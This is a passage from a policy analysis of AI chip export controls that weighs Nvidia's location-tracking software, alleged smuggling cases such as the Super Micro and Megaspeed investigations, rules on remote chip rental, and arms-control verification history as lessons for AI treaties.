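Companies had reasons to resist tracking whether or not it worked. Trade groups feared that a mandate would discourage export deals and drive customers to Chinese chipmakers. The measures could also hurt Nvidia's rival AMD and companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI that want to build data centres overseas.

Some foreign buyers may well dislike a chip that reports even a rough location to an American company. Nobody has published good evidence of how many would switch suppliers, but the partner scheme in Southeast Asia will provide some. If cloud companies there accept tracking to get chips sooner, the feared loss of trust is probably small, at least while demand exceeds supply. Chinese alternatives might look more attractive once Nvidia's chips are easier to get.

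The direct cost of the checks is a weaker objection. Servers for a worldwide ping system would cost no more than about $12.5 million a year, according to earlier estimates, and Eastland reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in a single quarter. Companies would also have to pay for installation, staff and investigating failed checks, but the larger risk to Nvidia is losing sales, including sales to buyers who would later have diverted the chips.

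Nvidia also disputed that chip diversion was much of a problem. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the press had found only an "insignificant" amount, tiny compared with the computing power China already had. Huang had earlier said there was no evidence of diversion. On 1 December he acknowledged to lawmakers for the first time that smugglers had taken some of Nvidia's chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia's top lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang*.

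The company could still argue that the amount was too small to justify tracking every exported chip. That is a reasonable question about costs and benefits, but companies can't settle it without checking. Representative John Moolenaar, who helped question both executives, said Teter was unaware of any checks on H200s after Nvidia shipped them to China under licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*. Moolenaar is a critic of the company, but if his account is accurate, Nvidia's top lawyer did not know of even an ordinary site visit, which needs no new technology.

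### How far the test supports the advocates

The timing of Nvidia's decisions is the best evidence that a lack of political will was the obstacle. Fleet Intelligence had been generally available for six months before Nvidia required neoclouds to use it, and no one reported a technical breakthrough in between. The political situation had changed, with an election, a public controversy and the prospect of a law. Nvidia announced the requirement the day before Huang's first interview with lawmakers. After his public hearing that week, the company described Fleet Intelligence, which it had introduced a year earlier, as a "new piece of technology."

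This evidence is stronger than Foster's account of what Nvidia told him. Foster co-sponsors the bill and was recalling a conversation, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The account is plausible mainly because Nvidia later sold something similar.

The technology did advance somewhat, however. Independent experts thought tracking was feasible in May 2025, but Nvidia confirmed its tracking software only seven months after the bill appeared. The threat of a mandate may have encouraged the company to build it, which would suggest that political will helps create technical readiness. Nvidia also had a commercial reason, since customers want software that warns them about overheating and faulty chips, and no public evidence shows which reason mattered more.

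Congress also moved towards a less demanding law, which would accept audits and certifications and let Commerce decide how much to require of companies. Part of the apparent growth in political will may therefore reflect agreement to a weaker bill. Lawmakers bundled tracking with two other chip measures in a defence bill that almost always passes, so a vote for the package is weak evidence of support for tracking alone.

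The small scale of Fleet Intelligence is another reason for caution. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, equal to about 0.5% of the estimated world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That is enough to show that it runs outside a laboratory, but not how often it would give wrong or missing locations if every exporter had to use it. Nvidia has not published an error rate.

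The most serious gap is that most customers so far have been willing. A mandate can make the same software more useful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 overseas cloud companies divert chips and refuse to install the software, even under a mandate. If 300 honest companies volunteer, 700 remain without the software, and an inspector who picks one of them at random has about a 3% chance of finding a smuggler. If a mandate persuades 940 of the 980 honest companies to join, only 60 companies remain, and the inspector's chance rises to one in three.

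The improvement comes entirely from greater willingness, with no change in the technology. But it depends on smugglers not joining. A smuggler could join, register the chips it kept and leave out the ones it sold. Nvidia would notice the missing chips only if it compared the registered chips with its sales records. A more capable smuggler could try to make the missing chips appear present, and no public test has shown whether Fleet Intelligence would detect that.

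The episode shows fairly clearly that lack of will was the main thing keeping location software off the chips of lawful overseas cloud companies. The company that made the software could have required it sooner, and did require it under pressure. It is still unknown whether the software can expose companies that try to deceive it, and a law that lets Commerce choose audits might not change that.

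The operating licences that Foster plans to propose in 2027 would require more political will and more advanced technology than the Chip Security Act, because each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. The Act could only reveal that a chip was in the wrong country, whereas a licensing system could also stop people from using it there, if smugglers were unable to bypass the check. Such a system would also come close to the kill switch that Nvidia warned about in 2025. Supporters of the current Act have used the absence of a kill switch to reassure the industry.

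## What export-control enforcement shows

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. An agency enforces the rules, and violators can face criminal penalties, but large numbers of the chips still seem to have reached China. The known cases give some idea of where enforcement failed and whether knowing the chips' location would have helped.

### How many chips have leaked

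Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken chips with the combined computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the quantities in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000.

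The share of smuggling that is detected is the hardest number to estimate. Epoch AI thought it was probably about 25% but might be anywhere from 10% to 80%. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did reach China, the total smuggled there would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, 520,000 at 25%, and about 160,000 at 80%.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had earlier estimated how much was smuggled in 2024 (CNAS, 2025), and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's comparison in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

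| Estimate | 2024 | 2024 and 2025 together |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but Epoch AI borrowed part of its model from CNAS, so they could share mistakes. Some of the underlying evidence comes from 132 listings for controlled chips that CNAS found on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable.

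The publicly alleged cases of diversion alone would involve computing power equal to about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, so it is hard to accept Nvidia's description of the known diversion as "insignificant". However, courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

The largest case concerns three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker: a co-founder who sat on its board, a manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside broker. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that the three had a Southeast Asian company buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that large numbers of servers went on to China. They allege that at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and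 mid-May 2025. The law presumes the defendants innocent.

According to the indictment, the scheme worked in four steps:

1. The Southeast Asian company ordered the servers and falsely claimed that it would use them itself.
2. Super Micro shipped the servers to the company, often after assembling them in the United States and sending them through Taiwan.
3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
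4. The conspirators filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors to count.

Super Micro's compliance staff did become suspicious. As the orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the two insiders worked to get the holds lifted, and that one arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it too.

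The replicas also had to pass a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Beforehand, the broker and another man allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing it. Smugglers had tried similar tricks before. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites a 2024 press investigation, which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

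A location check would probably have exposed the scheme much sooner. A replica has no working chip to sign the verifier's challenge, and a chip in China would reply too slowly to prove it was still in Southeast Asia. If each chip had been required to report within a month of delivery, the servers diverted in the spring of 2025 would have been overdue by about June. Super Micro's auditors saw the replicas in August, and prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026.

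Genuine servers still in their boxes can't reply to pings either, but officials could have asked the company to switch some on. Even without a worldwide ping system, an inspector could have caught a warehouse full of replicas by picking one machine at random, powering it up and requesting a signed attestation from its chips. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce accept periodic audits in place of pings, but an audit limited to counting boxes and reading labels would have missed the alleged fraud.

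The reports would also need to reach somebody outside the scheme, because insiders who could get a shipment released might have been able to explain away a few thousand chips that sent no reports.

### Megaspeed and the cost of a slow response

Officials suspected Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, long before they acted. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) dates the investigation to 2024, when Commerce noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

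Most of the public evidence on how many chips have been diverted comes from press reporting that Epoch AI cites. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2023 to November 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may have been in China, in storage, or somewhere else Nvidia did not look. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them.

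Megaspeed says it takes export rules extremely seriously and has hired an American law firm to verify its compliance, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. Singapore's government did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences related to false declarations about the servers, but its other investigations continue.

With regular location checks, officials would have known, perhaps as early as 2024, which of the 136,000 GPUs had never reported from an approved site. It is less clear that they would have acted on the information. Commerce added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in November 2026, 17 months after its agents had visited the company. American firms need a licence to sell to anyone on the list, and the government usually refuses to grant one.

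The delay caused a dispute inside the administration. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four departments had wanted the listing for months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained publicly that "commerce has the pen". Commerce denies a report that he confronted its secretary, Howard Lutnick, over the matter. Officials sometimes have good reason to delay a listing, because it can alert suspects to an investigation. That reason carries less weight once agents have questioned the company's chief executive.

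Tom's Hardware, citing the New York Times, reports that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

The response matters because a location report doesn't disable a chip. Once a chip is in China, its new owner can keep using it, though a blacklisted company may struggle to get spare parts and updates. Detecting a diverted chip mainly helps officials stop the next shipment.

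Suppose a smuggler buys $2.5 billion worth of servers at a steady rate over 24 months, or about $104 million a month. The table shows how much the smuggler gets before officials stop the sales.

| | Officials act 1 month after the first alert | Officials act 17 months after the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| First alert after 1 month | $0.2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| First alert after 12 months | $1.4 billion | $2.5 billion |

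Getting the alert 11 months earlier keeps about $1.1 billion worth of servers from reaching the smuggler if officials act quickly, but only about $0.6 billion if they are slow, so better technology helps more when a government is willing to use it.

### Smaller cases

An anonymous tip led police to investigate the main Singapore case, the home affairs minister said in The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025). Neither pings nor inspections had uncovered it. The minister said the servers had gone to Malaysia, which may not have been their final destination.

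The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes charges that the defendants lied to suppliers, including Dell and Super Micro, about who would hold or use the servers. Most of the charges concern three officers of the Aperia group of companies and purchases between November 2023 and February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the whole case involves roughly 15,600 H100s.

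A location check could have detected the move if the servers had gone on to China, but it might have missed a move from Singapore to nearby Malaysia. It also couldn't have revealed a false customer at the right address, and the charges are about false statements to suppliers.

Some American cases are even smaller. Prosecutors have charged three people with trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Pings can't help before a sale, so careful checks on the buyer matter more at that stage. But for small shipments that get through, pings may be the only affordable check, because an inspector's visit costs about the same whether a site has 100 chips or 10,000.

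### Are money and staff a third constraint?

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, has to investigate all these leads. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that BIS lacks the staff, tools and overseas presence to follow chips through global supply chains. CSIS would rather strengthen the agency than rely on features built into chips. It recommends more investigators, better supply-chain analysis, and attachés in places smugglers often ship through.

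The administration requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, which is less than the value of the servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of 2025. The agency also has to enforce controls on many goods besides AI chips.

As a hypothetical example, if BIS had 20 overseas teams and each inspected one site a week for 45 weeks a year, they would make 900 visits annually. The world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, so visiting each once would take 11 to 33 years. Visiting only the known sites above 10 megawatts would take about 4 to 18 months.

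Most small data centres probably hold no controlled chips. If location checks could clear 90% of the small sites, the same 20 teams could visit the rest in about one to three years. But the Super Micro replicas were in rented warehouses, which no list of data centres would include.

A shortage of money that lasts several years mostly reflects a lack of political will, because Congress sets BIS's budget, and even double that budget would be small compared with the value of the smuggled chips. Over a few months, a shortage of staff can be a separate constraint, because BIS can't quickly train experienced investigators or open foreign offices. Neither shortage explains why Commerce took so long to blacklist Megaspeed when other departments were already asking it to.

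The administration rejects the charge of weak enforcement. The joint statement on Megaspeed cites 17 defendants charged in six smuggling investigations under President Trump, and claims an eighteen-fold increase in penalties across export-control cases compared with the Biden administration. These figures show that the government is pursuing cases, but not what share of the smuggling it catches. A few very large fines could also account for much of the increase in penalties.

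Companies also need people to act on warnings. After questioning Nvidia's general counsel in December 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks said the company "had no real person in charge" of export compliance, according to the Cyprus Mail. Jensen Huang had named the general counsel as the person in charge, but the general counsel said he wasn't really. Nvidia says it has a team that works to keep its technology from bad actors. If location reports go to the chipmaker first, confusion over who is responsible could delay a response even when the software works.

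Congress has also considered paying for information. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their evidence. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the bill would also protect employees from retaliation and require a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. After the Senate passed it, the bill still needed House approval.

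The bill fits the evidence from Singapore, where a tip succeeded without any new technology. Employees may know who is really using a server, which a location check can't establish. The 60-day rule would make it harder for officials to ignore a warning, though it would not require them to finish the investigation or impose a penalty. Rewards might bring in more reports than BIS has the staff to investigate.

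### Renting a chip that never moves

A Chinese company can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them, and a rented chip passes every location check. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance trained AI models this way, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

For years, renting advanced chips to Chinese companies remotely seemed to be legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't expressly mention renting. BIS now claims that the 2023 rule covered rental all along, which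 National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says is likely to surprise many companies.

The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre will use its chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use, is exempt if the parties report it.

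The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre installed years ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs authorisation if it later starts providing restricted access. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the operator won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve this before going ahead.

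Some large gaps remain. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share computing resources or workloads. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in total, without crossing it. That would be awkward for one large training run, since the chips would have to work together, but it could suit a company running many separate copies of a finished model.

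Enforcing the rule also depends on documents, because a customer can rent computing power through a shell company, much as smugglers allegedly used false end users to buy servers. Officials would need reliable ownership records, access to the data centre's accounts and, in difficult cases, evidence of who was sending work to the chips.

For this problem, the law lagged behind the practice, and better location tools would not have fixed that. Part of the government was reluctant to act. BIS (2026) made the unusual announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government disagreed internally over whether to issue the rule.

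There was also some doubt about whether BIS had the legal authority to control rented computing. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, apparently because the agency thought it needed new powers. Companies that object to the new rule could use that history against BIS in court. A clear law would remove the doubt, but officials would still have to find out who the real customers were.

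### Clipper and the fear of hidden functions

Like the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, CSIS compares chip tracking to the Clipper chip of the 1990s. It argues that the reaction to Clipper cost American companies sales and damaged their reputation, while European and Asian firms advertised their alternatives as more private. It fears that tracking would give foreign chipmakers a similar opening.

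The comparison is useful, but a location check reveals much less than Clipper, which exposed private messages. Buyers of the most powerful AI chips also have few alternatives, while Clipper's customers could easily choose something else. Nvidia can reward customers who accept tracking, whereas most customers had little reason to accept Clipper's risk.

Suspicion of a hidden function can harm a chipmaker even when no such function exists. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims that the chips could track users or shut down remotely, which Nvidia strongly denied. No American law required chip tracking at the time, but that did not protect Nvidia from the accusation.

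CSIS wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to test tracking methods independently before Congress requires them. Such a review could reassure foreign customers that the software does only what its makers claim. It would also delay a mandate, though the institute could shorten the delay by combining its review with the limited trial that IAPS suggested. It could also have some of the testers try to cheat.

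## What arms-control history shows

A treaty on AI chips would require rival governments to accept checks on each other. Governments have argued over such checks since the 1950s, mostly in talks on nuclear weapons. Sometimes the detection technology was ready long before they would sign a treaty. At other times, simple tools were enough once a government accepted inspectors it had previously refused. Governments have also omitted from treaties what they could not verify.

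| Case | What verifiers could detect | What governments demanded | What they agreed | Which obstacle gave way first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1958–1963 | Tests in the air and at sea, and large underground tests | The US first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil; the Soviet Union offered three at most | A ban on all but underground tests | Neither; negotiators narrowed the ban |
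| Nuclear test ban, 1963–1996 | By the late 1960s, underground tests as small as Washington had wanted to detect in 1963 | Global sensors and on-site inspections | A complete ban, not in force | Technical |
| Missile limits, 1972 (SALT I) | Missiles, by satellite | The Soviet Union refused inspectors | Limits that satellites could check | Neither; negotiators relied on satellites |
| Missile cuts, 1987 and 1991 (INF, START I) | Declared missiles, by counting and measuring | Detailed declarations and inspections | Both | Political |
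| Civil nuclear material | Diversion from declared sites, but rarely secret sites | Wider access, after Iraq's secret programme came to light in 1991 | Wider access in most states without nuclear weapons | Political |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | Little, because civilian and weapons work look alike | Checks that protected commercial and defence secrets | Nothing | Neither |
| Warhead material, 1996–2002 (Trilateral Initiative) | Weapons plutonium in a sealed container | Proof that revealed no design secrets | No agreement to use the equipment | Technical, at least in prototype |

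### The 1963 test ban and what it left out

In July 1958, scientists met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes the meeting as in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviet Union regarded the technical talks as a formality before an inevitable treaty, while the United States wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

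Tests in the air or ocean were fairly easy to detect from their sound waves, radio waves or radioactive debris. The debris from an explosion deep underground stays trapped, so the only signal is seismic waves, which could also come from an earthquake. In 1958 the scientists had data from just one such explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT).

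The number of monitoring stations depended on the smallest explosion the system had to identify. Soviet experts proposed 100 to 110 stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British plan for about 170, which would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the unidentified events, which Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and Americans at 100. The National Security Archive (2003) notes that the experts' report was vague about who would staff the stations and how to decide when an inspection was necessary.

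This technical agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959, American negotiators reported that new underground tests, called Hardtack II, had raised the 90% threshold from 5 kilotons to about 20. The gloomier estimate does not seem to have been invented as a bargaining tactic, since in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, an American scientist privately tells colleagues that the new data are considerably more reliable than those from the Rainier test. An Air Force seismologist then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was about zero.

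Part of the error lay in the formula that related an explosion's yield to its seismic magnitude. In 1960 the two sides came close to banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75. If *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *m* the magnitude, American experts assumed that

*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*

which makes magnitude 4.75 equal to about 19 kilotons. Seismologists later found a different relation at the main Soviet test site:

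*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

At that site, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to an explosion of only 2.5 kilotons, because signal strength depends on the local rock and the region the waves cross. The proposed limit would have been more than seven times as strict there as the Americans believed.

Opponents of a ban also pointed to a way of cheating. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. A government panel thought a factor of ten more likely. The physics was sound, but such a cavity was hard to dig. In 1962 American engineers planned one for a 0.1-kiloton explosion, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it, even though they did not have to work in secret.

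The argument then narrowed to the number of inspections. The National Security Archive reports that the United States lowered its demand from 20 a year to between 8 and 10, and that President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet offer fell from three to none in late 1961, then returned to two or three. According to Daley, the United States ended at seven and the Soviet Union at three. Richards and Zavales say those numbers referred to unmanned seismic stations, which the two sides also disagreed about. By either account, they were only a few inspections apart.

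Even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections, they might not have reached a complete ban on nuclear tests. Richards and Zavales doubt that enough US senators would have supported one. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that America needed to test "in all environments" to achieve or maintain superiority. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Better sensors could have met his objection by making inspectors unnecessary, but the Joint Chiefs would still have wanted to keep testing.

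The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It had no verification provisions, because the parties assumed they could detect violations with their own instruments. According to the historian Barth, the treaty left out underground tests because the parties had failed in 1959 to agree on how to detect small ones. That was a real obstacle, though the generals' position suggests it was not the only one.

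The partial ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Over the next three decades, states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. An AI treaty that covered only the largest data centres could leave a similar gap.

### Decades of seismology before a complete ban

The failed negotiations did lead governments to pay for better science. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. A government panel recommended about $18 million a year, and the government provided the money.

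In the early 1960s seismologists found a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. The 1958 experts had relied on the first movement of the ground, which background noise often hides. The new method compared waves that travel through the Earth with waves that spread along its surface. One study found that most earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest surface waves from explosions of comparable size. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

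A 1969 SIPRI study, summarised in Console's *The GSE Story* (2025), found that seismologists could easily detect tests of 10 kilotons or more anywhere in the world but still had difficulty below one kiloton, especially if the tester muffled the explosion. A government that insisted on catching every small test could still call a complete ban unverifiable, but it would be asking for more than Washington had wanted in 1963.

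In 1973 two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional expert meetings would never produce a working system. They proposed a permanent group with a political mandate. The idea won support, and in 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members included scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies, and neutral countries such as Sweden and India.

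The group ran three global tests:

- In 1984, seismic stations exchanged short summaries of the signals they detected, mostly through the world's weather-reporting network.
- In 1991, they also exchanged the much larger recordings of the waves themselves. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them.
- From 1995 to 2000, the group's design for a single international data centre went through a full trial.

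These tests mainly used natural earthquakes, so Soviet and American scientists could try out the system together without either country disclosing a weapons test. Negotiators returned to a complete ban in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended, and had a final text by 1996. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, they had to take the group's work into account. The group had not created the political conditions for the negotiations, but its 18 years of preparation meant that negotiators did not have to design a seismic network from scratch.

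The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first. Eight had not done so when Baker (2023) reviewed its status in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Its monitoring system runs anyway, since states can host sensors without a treaty in force. The network of about 300 stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, and the organisation behind it spent roughly $100 million on verification in 2020. But political disagreement is holding back on-site inspections, the most intrusive part of the system, because they cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

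### Missiles, tape measures and a change of policy

In the missile treaties, a political change came before inspections. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the early 1970s because it feared espionage, so the SALT I agreements relied on satellites and other national means of monitoring. By 1987 its leaders no longer saw inspections as a serious danger, and they accepted inspectors under the INF Treaty.

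The inspectors' methods were mostly simple. Each side declared the number, type and location of its missiles. Inspectors then visited declared sites and counted and measured the missiles, sometimes with tape measures. Baker found that the INF Treaty and its successors for long-range weapons, START I and New START, allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year. In New START inspections, a soft cover over a missile's open front end let inspectors count its warheads without seeing their design.

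The most elaborate arrangement was at three missile assembly plants, where teams of 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and watched the exits day and night. They measured or weighed large objects leaving the plants and used an X-ray scanner only when necessary. New START dropped this continuous monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

START I also allowed for military secrecy. In a crisis, either side could suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces to protect them. An AI treaty might need a similar exception for military computing, though a state could use it to start a forbidden training run.

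These systems have worked well. Baker found only one allegation of a serious secret violation. The United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile 26 years after the INF Treaty entered into force, and then left the treaty. The case suggests that monitoring could uncover a violation, but shows that detection does not make the violator stop.

Simple inspections worked partly because having a banned missile was itself the violation. Inspectors could use the same approach to check how many AI chips a data centre has, but not to check a rule about training, which depends on what the chips are doing. The missile treaties therefore support the case for counting declared chips with today's tools, but provide little evidence about verifying workloads.

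### Nuclear sites that nobody declared

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). At first, the agency's inspectors concentrated on declared facilities. They sealed containers, installed cameras and compared each state's accounts with what they found. For the most sensitive material, the agency aimed for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion.

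Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these checks. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, which the agency missed. This fits the rule of thumb that a rational violator cheats where detection is least likely.

According to experts Baker cites, the gap had several causes. The negotiators assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report secret sites, and that most states could not build a complete nuclear fuel cycle on their own. They also considered far-reaching inspections politically unacceptable and had no good method for finding hidden facilities. Political will and technology were both lacking, and the negotiators' optimistic assumptions made the gap seem tolerable.

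In 1991, after the first Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. This led governments to negotiate a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to many more places, often at 24 hours' notice. The IAEA also found that its existing agreements let it take environmental samples, which it had not been doing. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and look for particles of nuclear material.

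Nuclear safeguards under the IAEA's Additional Protocol still depend heavily on tips from intelligence agencies. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether undeclared nuclear activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. This is a discouraging precedent for finding undeclared chips, which, unlike nuclear material, leave no particles for inspectors to collect.

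### A failed protocol and unused equipment

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating a protocol to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to technology that is hard to tell apart from ordinary industry, and partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

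Nobody can reliably say how much each of these causes contributed, but a better tool would have removed some of them. A test that detected weapons work without exposing a company's processes would have solved the detection problem and eased most of the worry about commercial secrets. It might also have reassured governments with classified research on defences against biological attack. But it could not have settled the dispute over export controls, which was about who could buy equipment and materials. Better technology would therefore have helped a great deal, though perhaps not enough to save the protocol.

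A lack of political will held back the Trilateral Initiative more than technology did. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began developing ways to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing how the weapons worked. Engineers built prototypes with an "information barrier", which takes sensitive measurements inside a closed system and shows the inspector only whether the material passes. The project ended in 2002, and neither government put the equipment to use.

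This is evidence that building a good tool does not by itself create demand for it. It is weaker evidence that the technology was fully ready, because neither government had to rely on the prototypes with a real agreement at stake.

### Comparing agreements with each other

Individual cases can mislead, so Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, compared 31 arms-control agreements from a database at Uppsala University. They gave each a score from 0 to 100 for the intensity of its verification, based on six features:

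- the number of verification mechanisms;
- the depth of access for inspectors;
- whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or refuse them;
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover;
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties;
- provisions for states to monitor with their own satellites and other equipment.

The first two features carry the most weight, followed by automatic inspections and coverage of the weapon's life.

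| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on verification on average, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues argue that political conditions explain the exceptions better than the weapons' danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks from the other, whereas agreements among many states tended to have weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. For AI, they expect governments to accept reporting duties and checks triggered by specific events before they accept deep access to models or training data.

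The study came out of a two-day research event, and its authors chose the weights themselves. They sensibly publish a tool that lets readers change the weights and see how the ranking changes. A bigger problem is that the score measures what a treaty provides for, not how well it works. The 1963 test ban has no verification provisions to count, yet Baker found no clear violation of it.

The scores also cannot separate the effect of politics from that of technical difficulty. The Biological Weapons Convention could score 18.8 because governments lacked the will for inspections, because biological work is hard to inspect, or for both reasons. Wan and colleagues did not measure the two separately, so their results fit the view that politics matters a great deal but do not show that it matters more than technology.

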